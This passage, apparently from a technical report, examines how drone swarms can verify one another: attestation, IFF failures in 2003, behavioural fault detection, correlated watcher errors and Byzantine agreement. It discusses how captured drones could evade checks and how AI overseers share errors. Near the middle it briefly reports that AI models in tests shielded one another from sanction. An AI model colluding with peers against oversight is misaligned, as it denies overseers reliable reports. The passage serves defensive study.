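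A captured drone is a bigger problem, because an enemy who learns all its keys can build clones and forge the results of that drone and every device below it in the tree. Asokan and colleagues list military drones among the devices whose physical security an operator may not be able to ensure. One remedy is to have both the parent and the grandparent check each device, but this works only if the enemy has not captured two neighbouring devices. In a balanced tree of ten drones with two branches at each level, 61 of the 120 possible sets of three drones include a parent and its child, so this defence would fail about half the time if an enemy captured three drones at random.

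The other main remedy assumes that the enemy must remove a device from the field for some minimum time to extract its keys. The swarm checks that every device is present at intervals shorter than that time and excludes any device that misses a check. Jamming would make uncompromised drones miss checks too, and the checks would not detect a drone that the enemy altered before launch, because it would never be absent.

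### Networks that keep changing

*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) does not use the tree. Protected code on each device checks the device's software against a list of approved hashes at times set by a secret schedule. The device then broadcasts a status list with two bits for every member: 00 for compromised, 10 for healthy and 11 for unknown. When it receives a neighbour's list, it keeps the lower value for each member, so "healthy" replaces "unknown" and "compromised" replaces both. After enough exchanges the lists agree, and an operator can collect the result from any uncompromised device within range.

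In a simulation of about 8,200 moving devices that each broadcast twice a second, 95% of the devices had the results for 95% of the reachable devices in under 70 seconds. Ten drones broadcasting at that rate would send 1,200 messages a minute, 20 times their limit. But if all ten were in range of each other, one broadcast of about 31 bytes from each would be enough.

The "unknown" status improves on SEDA because it separates missing evidence from evidence of tampering. However, the version that Ambrosin and colleagues tested uses one shared key, and they exclude physical capture. An enemy with that key could broadcast a list that marks every uncompromised drone as 00, and the rule of keeping the lower value would make those false entries permanent. Individual keys would identify the sender without verifying the list.

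Other designs rely more on peers. *Swarm-Net* (2024) describes SAFE<sup>d</sup>, in which devices hold security proofs for one another and need no outside verifier. In ESDRA, by Boyu Kuang and colleagues, neighbours attest each other and send accusations about any device that fails. The network then combines the neighbours' reports, taking into account each reporter's trust value. Of the schemes here, ESDRA comes closest to peer verification, and it does not depend on a single verifier that an enemy could capture or jam.

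Some recent work addresses fixed networks rather than moving groups. Hsu and colleagues designed their scheme, ESAU, for settings such as a smart factory, with a cloud server that collects the results, so a swarm out of contact could not use it. In simulation, ESAU checked 100,000 devices in 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the shape of the tree, and was slower than SEDA. These times may be optimistic, because a separate test of a single path five layers deep took 5.3 seconds, and a binary tree of 100,000 devices has about 17 layers.

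### What a correct measurement leaves open

A drone can pass attestation and still break its constraints if an enemy feeds its sensors false data. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and Shrestha and colleagues explain that an attacker needs only a slightly stronger signal to replace them. They attribute the capture of a US RQ-170 surveillance drone to jamming and false GPS signals. In the ten-drone group, false signals could lead a drone into the zone around the hospital while its approved software calculated that the drone was outside. A neighbour that measured the drone's position with its own camera or radar might detect the error, unless the neighbour's estimate of its own position was also wrong.

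A measurement also describes only the moment when the device makes it. Hsu and colleagues propose a full check every 30 to 60 minutes, with the device reading its own registers every few seconds in between. The gap between full checks could be longer than a drone's flight. In *ERASMUS* (2017), devices measure themselves on a schedule, so a verifier that arrives later can find traces of an earlier infection. Malware that arrives and leaves between two measurements would still escape detection, which is one reason for PADS to keep its schedule secret. Some attacks leave the stored software intact and change only the order in which its instructions run. Ordinary hashes miss these attacks, and detecting them requires a record of the instructions the device executed.

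Attestation cannot detect faults in the approved software either. The drones that proposed attacks on white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial would presumably have passed, since nothing in the account of the trial suggests tampering. A hash identifies the exact file of a learned model but doesn't show how the model will classify a vehicle it has never encountered. If a supplier inserts malicious code before the operator computes the expected hash, that hash will be computed from the infected software, and every infected drone will match it. Peers therefore also need to check what a machine does.

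### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the oldest fielded example of machines checking other machines. A radar station or aircraft transmits a challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft being checked automatically replies with a code. In 2003, coalition forces in Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. IFF tests whether an aircraft belongs to friendly forces, but not what software it runs or how it behaves.

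A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be broken or the interrogator may lack the right codes. This difference mattered, or may have mattered, in three incidents involving US Patriot air defence batteries in the 2003 war. According to FlightGlobal (2004), a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members. On 25 March a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, and on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing the pilot.

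The British inquiry into the first incident found failures on both sides of the exchange. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that ground crew found the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment working before engine start, and that the navigator later checked the switches at the right times. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the fault.

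The Patriot battery could interrogate in Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. Its computer used very broad criteria to recognise missiles that home in on radars, and the Tornado's descent towards its base matched them. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired under their rules of engagement. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

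The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The batteries operated largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

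A missing reply was poor evidence because friendly flights far outnumbered ballistic missiles. If the transponder had failed on only one sortie in a hundred, 410 friendly flights would have been silent, about 46 for every ballistic missile. Similarly, in a jammed swarm, many more drones could be silent because they are out of contact than because they have been captured. A rule that treats silence as proof of capture would then mostly flag uncompromised drones.

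The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, sharing more information between systems and giving operators more control. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of IFF failure. A similar check after launch would let a drone's peers find a broken transmitter before they had to decide what a missing reply meant.

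The US military has since introduced Mode 5, a newer encrypted system. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes it as a secure way to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder. Identifying neutral and enemy platforms still requires other methods.

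## Judging another machine by what it does

A drone with valid keys and approved software can still violate its constraints, so its neighbours also need to observe what it does. They can compare its reported position with a measured distance, its claims about the surroundings with their own sensor data, and its movement with what the task requires. Researchers have tried these comparisons on small robots and in simulation, mostly to find faults. Captured drones are harder to detect than faulty ones because the enemy can choose behaviour that passes the checks.

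### Position, claims and movement

The strength of a radio signal gives a rough check on the sender's position. In *Exogenous Fault Detection and Recovery Solutions in Swarm Robotics*, Khadidos (2017) had each robot use signal strength to estimate its distance from a sender, and treat the sender as suspect if that distance did not fit the coordinates in its message. Suppose drone 4 reports a position 500 metres from drone 5, but drone 5 measures a distance of 350 metres. If the measurement is accurate to within 20 metres, the 150-metre difference is too large to be measurement error.

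Drone 5 still cannot determine which of the two positions is wrong, because its own GPS may be at fault. A captured drone could also report any false position 350 metres from drone 5 without creating a discrepancy. More observers make a false position harder to hide, because if all the drones fly at the same height, exact distances from three observers that are not in a straight line fit only one point. But if false signals shifted every drone's calculated position by the same distance in the same direction, the measured distances would still match the reported positions. Detecting that shift requires an outside reference, such as a landmark in a camera image.

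Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, convert these discrepancies into a probability that false signals have misled a drone. Neighbours whose positions seem reliable then help to calculate where the drone really is. This method assumes that the drone has been deceived rather than compromised, which may well be true. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) separates the two possibilities by giving each robot one trust score for its reported position, calibrated on real GPS-spoofing data, and another for how well it carries out requests. A captured drone that reports its true position would keep a good position score whatever else it did.

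Two drones that can see the same area can easily check each other's claims about it. In an example with five drones, *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) treats what a drone sees as knowledge and what others tell it as belief. A report fails the check if it places the sender or a third drone somewhere the observer can see is empty, or if it describes a square of the map differently from what the observer sees. The drones first make calibration flights to learn how far each of them can see, because otherwise an observer might treat the reports of every drone beyond its range as false.

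*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) sets numerical limits for a similar audit. A drone counts another's report about a small cell of space as wrong only if it has itself seen at least 70% of the area around the cell and neither it nor a sender it trusts has reported the same value nearby. It vouches for a sender once it has checked at least 2,000 of the sender's cells and found at most 1% of them wrong. A captured drone could therefore report 1,980 cells correctly and 20 falsely and still pass. Those errors may do little harm to a map of a building, but they could matter a great deal if they all concerned one target.

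A robot's movement can reveal faults that don't show in its messages. *Bugs with Features* (2025) notes that a robot may keep broadcasting after it gets stuck, so neighbours that rely on its messages may not detect the fault. If they also steer by its position, they can get stuck near it. Judging movement by camera is difficult because the image combines the neighbour's motion with the observer's own. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how likely a robot's movement is, given the other robots' positions, as a group spreads out over an area. It then uses these estimates to classify robots as normal or antagonistic.

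### Robots that detect each other's faults

In an early method inspired by fireflies (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009), each robot flashed its lights at regular intervals and adjusted its timing until the whole group flashed together, so a robot that stopped flashing stood out. *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, a summary from IRIDIA, their laboratory in Brussels, reports that robots detected failed neighbours correctly and promptly, and that a group with simulated self-repair survived fairly high failure rates. Christensen adds in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* that a robot which detects a less serious fault in itself can stop flashing to alert the others.

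Flashing shows only that a robot can still flash. A robot with a broken wheel would pass unless it detected the fault itself, and a captured drone would keep flashing. The robots also always treated a missing flash as a fault. In a jammed swarm, a radio version of this rule could label working machines as faulty, just as treating a missing IFF reply as proof of hostility could label friendly ones as enemies.

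Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, had robots judge each other's behaviour instead. They simulated 20 small wheeled robots in an arena three metres square. The method has four steps:

1. Each robot answers six yes-or-no questions about every neighbour it can observe. Two ask whether the neighbour has other robots close to it, one whether it is moving, and three how often it turns in different circumstances.
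2. Neighbouring robots share their answers and keep the majority answer to each question.
3. Each robot runs a model of the immune system, in which simulated cells learn to tolerate common patterns of behaviour and react to rare ones. It classifies a neighbour as abnormal if the model reacted to that neighbour for most of the past nine seconds.
4. The robots vote on each neighbour and pass the result through the group.

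Tarapore and colleagues gave one robot a fault and measured how much of the time the group identified it. In four simple tasks, such as flocking, the group identified five types of fault, including stuck wheels, an average of 89% of the time. The average was 55% when the robot's front obstacle sensors detected nothing, because the other robots moved out of its way, which hid the fault. It was 32% when the sensor that locates other robots gave random errors. In a more complex foraging task, the group identified this last fault 1% of the time, because the robots hardly used the sensor for most of that task, so the faulty one behaved like the rest.

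When all 20 robots worked properly, the group accepted them as normal 97% to 99% of the time. The worst false alarms came in two flocking runs, where a few robots started far from the others and took up to two minutes to find them, so their behaviour was unusual even though they had no fault. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots Based on Behavioral Outlier Detection* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) later tested the approach on seven physical robots in three tasks. The robots reliably detected hardware faults in each other, even when the group changed its behaviour during a run.

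The method would be much less reliable against a captured drone. The three questions about turning rely partly on data that the observed robot reports about itself, which an enemy could falsify. The method also treats whatever most robots do as normal. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2025) notes that such detectors cannot easily find faults that affect a majority. If false GPS signals led eight of the ten drones into the zone around the hospital, the group might tolerate those eight and flag the two that stayed outside. Checking the drones against the written boundary would avoid this error, as long as the observers knew their own positions.

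O'Keeffe's own detector also stores patterns of known faults, so it relies less on what the majority is doing. He designed it for gradual wear, which can affect every robot at once. In simulations of a foraging task, it allowed swarms to maintain 70% to 97% of their performance in perfect conditions. Capture is a harder problem than wear, however, because an enemy can change a captured robot's behaviour to avoid detection.

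### Test tasks and Bayes' rule

Watching a captured drone reveals little if it obeys every rule until it attacks. Wang and colleagues instead propose that a swarm manager mix short test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given point, with the real ones. The manager measures how long the drone takes and how far from the point it ends up. Wang and colleagues assume that a captured drone, which they call an insider, often saves energy for a later attack and so performs worse.

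After each test, the manager uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the drone is an insider. Wang and colleagues describe this step in words. In symbols, if I means that the drone is an insider, L that it is legitimate and b is the behaviour in the test, the rule is:

P(I | b) = P(b | I) × P(I) / [P(b | I) × P(I) + P(b | L) × P(L)]

P(I) is the probability before the test, and P(b | I) is how often an insider would behave this way. Suppose that 20% of the drones are insiders, and that insiders arrive late in 30% of tests and legitimate drones in 5%. One late arrival raises the probability from 20% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. A second raises it to 90%. The manager would admit drones it rates as credible, reject those it does not, and refer uncertain cases to the drone's neighbours, who compare their past interactions with that drone.

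The result depends heavily on the assumption that insiders perform worse. With the same figures, arriving on time in ten tests in a row lowers the probability that a drone is an insider to about 1%, so an insider that deliberately passed every test would look more trustworthy than an average drone. If insiders and legitimate drones perform equally well, P(b | I) equals P(b | L) and a correct calculation leaves the probability at 20%. Ba, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem in *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks*, in which a drone secretly jams its own swarm but adjusts its power so that the interference resembles ordinary fluctuation. Their analysis includes cases in which the defender cannot distinguish a jammer from a harmless drone by signal quality.

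Wang and colleagues tested their whole defence, which includes the test tasks, in a simulation of 500 drones with 20% insiders. During a GPS-spoofing attack, it had the lowest combined penalty for delay, energy use and risk of drifting off course among the four strategies they compared. They do not report how many insiders the test tasks caught or how many legitimate drones the tasks wrongly rejected, the figures that matter most for peer verification.

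The design also relies on a central manager. Drones out of contact with their operator would have to set the tests themselves, and a captured drone might be the one that sets them. Testing each of the ten drones once a minute, with one message for the order and one for the reply, would use 20 of the group's 60 messages. The tests may still be worth those messages if they resemble real tasks closely enough, because an insider would have to do useful work to stay hidden. A method by Piana and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues review, checks whether a drone's radio signal changes as it should when the drone is ordered to move, which is harder to fake.

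### When most flags are wrong

A flag here means a watcher's conclusion, before it sends any accusation, that another drone is faulty or captured. How often flags are right depends on both the quality of the check and how many drones the enemy has captured. Suppose one of 100 drones has been captured, and a check flags captured drones 95% of the time and uncompromised ones 2% of the time. An average round produces 0.95 correct flags and 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 false ones, so about 32% of the flags are right.

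A group could require two watchers to flag the same drone. The table shows the average number of flags per round, assuming that each watcher has a separate 95% chance of catching the captured drone:

| Rule | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher | 0.95 | 1.98 | 32% |
| Two watchers with independent errors | 0.90 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Two watchers that both wrongly flag the same drone 1% of the time | 0.90 | 0.99 | 48% |

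If the watchers' errors are independent, both wrongly flag the same uncompromised drone only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. In the last row, each watcher is just as accurate, but both wrongly flag the same drone 25 times as often because when one does, there is a 50% chance that the other does too. Requiring two watchers to agree also means the group misses the captured drone about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

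The 2% rate of false flags is not especially pessimistic. Tarapore and colleagues' simulated robots misclassified working neighbours 1% to 3% of the time, in a small arena and with nobody trying to deceive them. Repeated checks make a false flag more likely. If a drone checks an uncompromised neighbour once a minute, with an independent 2% chance of error each time, it has about a 70% chance of falsely flagging that neighbour at least once within an hour.

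In the ten-drone group with three captured drones, by contrast, the same check would produce 2.85 correct flags and 0.14 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. In practice the number of captured drones is unknown, so a commander who expects few captures should demand more evidence before the group acts on a flag than one who has good reason to think the enemy has broken into the network.

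*SHIELD*, a framework for controlling drone swarms with a co-author at the US Army Research Laboratory, calculates how little evidence supports a judgement. It uses this figure to adjust trust between drones and to decide when to refer a case to a human. A drone that is out of contact can still record that its evidence is weak but cannot refer the case to anyone.

### Watchers that make the same mistakes

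When two drones have the same camera and recognition software, one drone's report is weak confirmation of the other's. If low sun makes a neighbour appear to be inside the forbidden zone, both drones may make the same mistake, especially if they view the neighbour from a similar angle. They can also miss the same violation. These shared errors may come from the software, as with the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial, or from a shared source of data such as GPS.

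Writing the software separately may not be enough to prevent shared failures. Engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program independently, the versions would rarely fail together and a majority vote would correct most errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with a simplified missile-defence problem. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

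Knight and Leveson ran each of 27 programs on a million test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. The statistical test for independence gave a value of 100.51, and any value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level.

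Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, which would explain the common faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. The programmers had not copied each other, and common faults appeared across both universities.

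Knight and Leveson defended their experiment against attacks from advocates of the method in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small problem, and they concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless. The same caution applies to the 96% for drones in the table. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on an assumption that someone would have to test.

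Recent measurements of AI models support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models more often give the same wrong answer when they share a developer or base architecture, or when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This complicates peer verification because replacing each watcher with a better one could make their remaining errors more alike.

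Using models from different developers does not remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. OpenAI's model was GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed, so the exact figure may not hold for current models.

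*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied pairs of models that checked written claims. Both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer, reduced this to 9.1%. The probes helped because they were more accurate, not more independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for errors in the models' answers.

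In the example with 100 drones, if the two watchers' false flags had a correlation of even 0.25, both would wrongly flag the same uncompromised drone about 0.53% of the time, and 63% of their joint flags would be right instead of 96%. This is only an illustration, since the models were judging text and a drone's recognition software may behave quite differently. AI models have also shielded one another from sanction in tests. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports this behavior in every model it evaluated.

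Watchers are more useful to each other if they rely on different evidence. One drone might measure a suspect's distance by radio while another compares a camera image with landmarks. But if both take their own positions from GPS, one false signal could mislead them together. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail at once and change the design to prevent them, rather than trusting chance to make their designs different. Swarm designers could do the same by exposing pairs of watchers to glare, jamming and false GPS signals, and counting how often both are wrong.

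Communication can also make watchers less independent. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) models drones that report whether a target is present and receive a higher reward when their reports agree with their neighbours'. Captured drones can exploit this to mislead the others gradually, so that a false report seems to have many independent sources. Tarapore and colleagues' robots shared their observations before classifying a neighbour, which reduced sensor noise but made their later votes rest partly on the same data. For reports to count as independent, each drone should sign its own observation before it receives any others.

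## Reaching a joint verdict when some machines lie

After several drones sign their own observations of a suspect, they have to combine those observations into one verdict, though some of the drones may have been captured. A captured drone can cast a false vote, and it can also tell one neighbour that the suspect broke a rule and another that it did not, so that uncompromised drones receive different messages and reach opposite verdicts.

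Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper, generals besieging a city communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. The US Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command helped fund the work, and one of its examples is a missile defence system that takes a majority vote among several computing sites.

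### Three machines and one liar

Lamport and colleagues set two requirements for handling a report. All uncompromised machines must use the same version of it, and if the sender is uncompromised, they must use the version it sent.

Three machines cannot meet both requirements if one of them may be lying and messages carry no signatures. Suppose drone A has watched a suspect and tells B and C either "violation" or "no violation". B and C then tell each other what they heard from A. B could be in either of these situations:

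- A is uncompromised and sends "violation" to both. C is captured and tells B that A sent it "no violation".
- A is captured and sends "violation" to B but "no violation" to C. C truthfully passes this on to B.

B receives the same messages in both cases. It must accept "violation" in the first because A is uncompromised, so it must also accept "violation" in the second. By the same reasoning, C must accept whatever A sent it directly. So when A is the liar, B records a violation and C does not.

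Larger groups need at least 3f + 1 machines to reach agreement when f of them lie. If nine drones could agree despite three liars, three computers could agree despite one, because each computer could run the programs of three drones and one captured computer would account for only three lying drones. Since three computers cannot do this, nine drones cannot either. The smallest group that can agree with three captured drones is therefore ten.

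Lamport and colleagues also give a method that works at this minimum size. With four machines, one of them a liar, each recipient passes the report on to the other two recipients and takes the majority of the three versions it then has. With more liars, the recipients must also relay what others relayed to them. For ten drones, three of them liars, a single report takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages, which would take about an hour at the allowed 60 messages a minute.

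A lying drone could not tell different neighbours different things if they all heard the same transmissions. Radio only partly ensures this, because a captured drone could transmit at low power or use a directional antenna so that only some of the others hear it.

### What signatures change

Suppose A has to sign its report. C can no longer falsely claim that A sent it "no violation", because C cannot produce A's signature on those words. If A signs both versions, B and C find the contradiction when they exchange them, and the signatures prove that A lied. B and C can then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as treating the report as missing. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method works for any number of liars, as long as the uncompromised machines can reach each other without relying on liars to relay their messages.

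The method also assumes that every message arrives and that a machine can tell when another has failed to send one. Jamming can violate both assumptions. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) covers networks that may lose or delay messages for an unknown time before becoming reliable. In such networks, signatures no longer reduce the number of machines required below 3f + 1.

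When jamming blocks some messages, three captured drones out of nine can cause the other six to reach conflicting verdicts. Suppose the drones are in three groups of three. Group P observed no violation, group R observed one, and the enemy has captured group Q. Jamming blocks all messages between P and R. Q signs "no violation" in its messages to P and "violation" in its messages to R. P cannot rule out that R is three captured drones keeping silent, and a method that tolerates three liars must let the other six decide without them. P therefore decides "no violation", and R, for the same reason, decides "violation". The signatures do not expose Q in time, because Q has forged nothing and P and R cannot compare its contradictory messages until the jamming stops.

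### A quorum of seven

A quorum is the number of machines that must agree before a decision takes effect. For ten drones, of which up to three may be captured, the quorum must be seven. If it were higher, three captured drones could block any decision by withholding their votes. A lower quorum would allow contradictory decisions, because two groups of six drones may share only two members, and both could be captured drones that voted for both decisions. Two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one shared member is uncompromised and will not support both decisions. No quorum would work for nine drones, because it would have to be at least seven to prevent contradictions and at most six to prevent obstruction.

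A partition is a break in communications that splits the network into groups that cannot reach each other. If jamming splits the ten drones into six and four, neither group can collect seven votes, even if all six drones in the larger group are uncompromised. If each group instead decided by a majority of the members still in contact, all three captured drones could be in the group of four, where they would outvote the one uncompromised drone.

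Dwork and colleagues' protocols never produce contradictory decisions, however bad the communications are, but they may not produce any decision until messages have arrived reliably for long enough. This can be too late, since a drone flying at 20 metres per second can reach the hospital 25 seconds after entering the 500-metre zone around it. The drones therefore need a default action to follow until they reach a verdict, just as Lamport and colleagues' generals retreat if they receive no order.

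Drones lost in combat count toward the same limit as captured ones. In a group of ten that needs seven votes, if three captured drones stay silent and the enemy shoots down a fourth, the remaining six are one vote short. Allowing for four captured or lost drones would take a group of 13.

A quorum also secures agreement without guaranteeing that the verdict is true. If each drone votes on what it has seen, a false verdict needs votes from at least four uncompromised drones as well as the three captured ones. Those four might all be wrong for the same reason, such as low sun on identical cameras. A true verdict can fail too, because if the captured drones withhold their votes, all seven uncompromised drones have to support it, and perhaps only two or three were close enough to see anything.

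Lamport and colleagues' approach avoids part of this difficulty. The drones first agree on what each of them reported, including "saw nothing", and then each applies the same rule to the same list. The rule would still have to require at least four reports of a violation, since three could come from captured drones. A violation that only three drones witnessed would therefore go unconfirmed.

Robot experiments suggest that groups start having trouble before the number of faulty robots reaches the theoretical limit. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), in which robots vote on what they observe, puts that limit at about a third of the swarm, or four faulty robots in 12 and 16 in 48. Agreement took much longer with three or four attackers. With four, a single honest mistake by another robot could delay agreement, or lead to a wrong verdict if the mistake matched the attackers' claim. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered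 Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends assuming by default that some robots in a group are compromised, but still lists quorums based on independent sensing as a subject for research.

### Filtering extreme reports

Drones sometimes need to agree on a number instead of a verdict, such as a suspect's distance from the hospital. They can do this by repeatedly averaging their own estimate with their neighbours'. But plain averaging is easy to sabotage, because one drone that never changes its estimate can pull all the others' estimates to its own.

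The W-MSR filter (short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced) makes averaging safer. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, describe it in full. The designer chooses a number F, the most liars that the filter should tolerate, and each machine then repeats three steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest of the values below its own.
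3. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it never discards.

Suppose F is 1, a drone's own value is 10, and its neighbours report 9, 11, 12 and 90. The drone discards 9 and 90, then averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. A plain average of all five values would be 26.4. Discarding the 9, which was a good value, has little effect on the average.

If no machine has more than F lying neighbours, the filter keeps the uncompromised machines' values within the range of their starting values, though a liar can still steer the result within that range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 machines whose starting values lay between 0 and 1. A single liar drove the others outside this range under plain averaging but could not do so with the filter. It could still have brought them to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it.

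This limits the filter's use for verdicts. If the uncompromised drones' estimates ran from 20 metres outside the forbidden zone to 20 metres inside it, one captured drone could pull the common estimate to either side of the boundary and so decide whether the group recorded a violation. The estimates also converge but may never become equal, so someone has to choose in advance how close is close enough.

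### Robustness and connectivity

The filter can fail even when no machine lies, if the machines are linked in the wrong way. Suppose eight machines form two groups of four, and each is linked to the other three in its own group and to two in the other group. F is 2, and one group starts at 0 and the other at 100. Each machine at 0 receives two values of 100 and discards both as extreme, and each machine at 100 likewise discards two values of 0, so no value ever changes.

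Connectivity, the usual measure of a network's strength, does not detect this problem. It is the smallest number of machines whose removal would split the network, and here it is five, which is high for eight machines. Later papers sometimes confuse connectivity with the property the filter needs. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) states that a connectivity of 2F + 1 is enough for the filter. When F is 2, 2F + 1 is five, so this eight-machine network is a counterexample.

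LeBlanc and colleagues use robustness instead. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups that share no machines, at least one group contains a machine with r or more neighbours outside its own group. That machine receives too many outside values to discard them all. The network of eight machines is 2-robust but not 3-robust, because no machine in either group of four has three neighbours outside its own group.

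The required robustness depends on what the liars can do:

| Liars | Condition on the network |
|---|---|
| At most F in total, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | For any two separate groups, either every machine in one of them has F + 1 neighbours outside its group, or at least F + 1 machines across the two groups do. This is necessary and sufficient. |
| At most F among any machine's neighbours, each sending the same value to all its neighbours | (2F + 1)-robustness is sufficient. |
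| At most F in total, able to send different values to different neighbours | The uncompromised machines on their own must form an (F + 1)-robust network. This is necessary and sufficient. |

If three of the ten drones are captured and can send different values to different neighbours, the seven uncompromised drones must form a 4-robust network. They do if all seven are in range of each other, but losing three of the 21 links between them can break the condition, for example if one drone loses contact with three of the other six.

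Checking the condition means examining every pair of non-overlapping groups. Ten drones have 28,501 such pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but the number roughly triples with each added drone, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method for networks in general. Moving drones do not need a robust network all the time. In a simulation with one liar, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine of every ten time steps, and the values still converged, though more slowly.

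*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* reports a machine-checked proof of the filter's main theorem. The theorem held, but checking it exposed several gaps in the original proof. Lamport and colleagues had warned that they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics in which informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors than this one.

### Accusations and the blocklist

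The filter discards suspicious values in every round but does not identify the robots sending them. Wardega and colleagues' Decentralized Blocklist Protocol is designed to identify lying robots so that the others can ignore them from then on. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* lists the protocol among current defences, alongside discarding extreme values and judging trust from radio signals.

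Each robot starts with an identity from a central authority and signs its messages. If a message contradicts what a robot has observed, the robot signs an accusation that names the message's original sender. The others rebroadcast the accusation until it reaches the whole group. Each robot then uses the accusations it holds to calculate which robots to ignore.

The rules for making an accusation depend on the task. In target tracking, robots follow a moving target that most of them cannot see, using reports from those that can. A robot accuses the source of a report in any of four cases:

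- The report arrived sooner than a message could have travelled from the claimed position.
- The claimed position is so close that the robot should see the target itself, but it does not.
- The robot does see the target, and the target could not have moved there from the claimed position in the time available.
- Two reports from the same source imply that the target moved faster than its maximum speed.

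In the simulations, a robot could see about 0.9 metres. Suppose the target can move at most 0.1 metres per time step, and a report three steps old places it 0.5 metres from the robot. The target can have moved at most 0.3 metres since then, so it should still be within 0.8 metres and visible. If the robot does not see it, the report was false.

### Blocking one robot from each pair, and its partner

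The robots cannot simply trust an accusation, because the accuser may be lying. But if uncompromised robots never accuse each other, at least one of the two robots in every accusation is compromised. Each robot can therefore represent the accusations as a network that links each accuser to the robot it accused, with at least one compromised robot on every link.

The robot next finds a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no robot appears twice. Each of these links includes a different liar, so the matching cannot have more links than the group has liars. The robot blocks every robot in the matching because it cannot tell the liars from their accusers.

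Wardega and colleagues illustrate this with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6. Robots 1 and 6 are liars and report false positions for the target. Robot 0 goes to the position that robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3 can see the real target and accuses both liars. The four accusations are 0–1, 5–6, 3–1 and 3–6.

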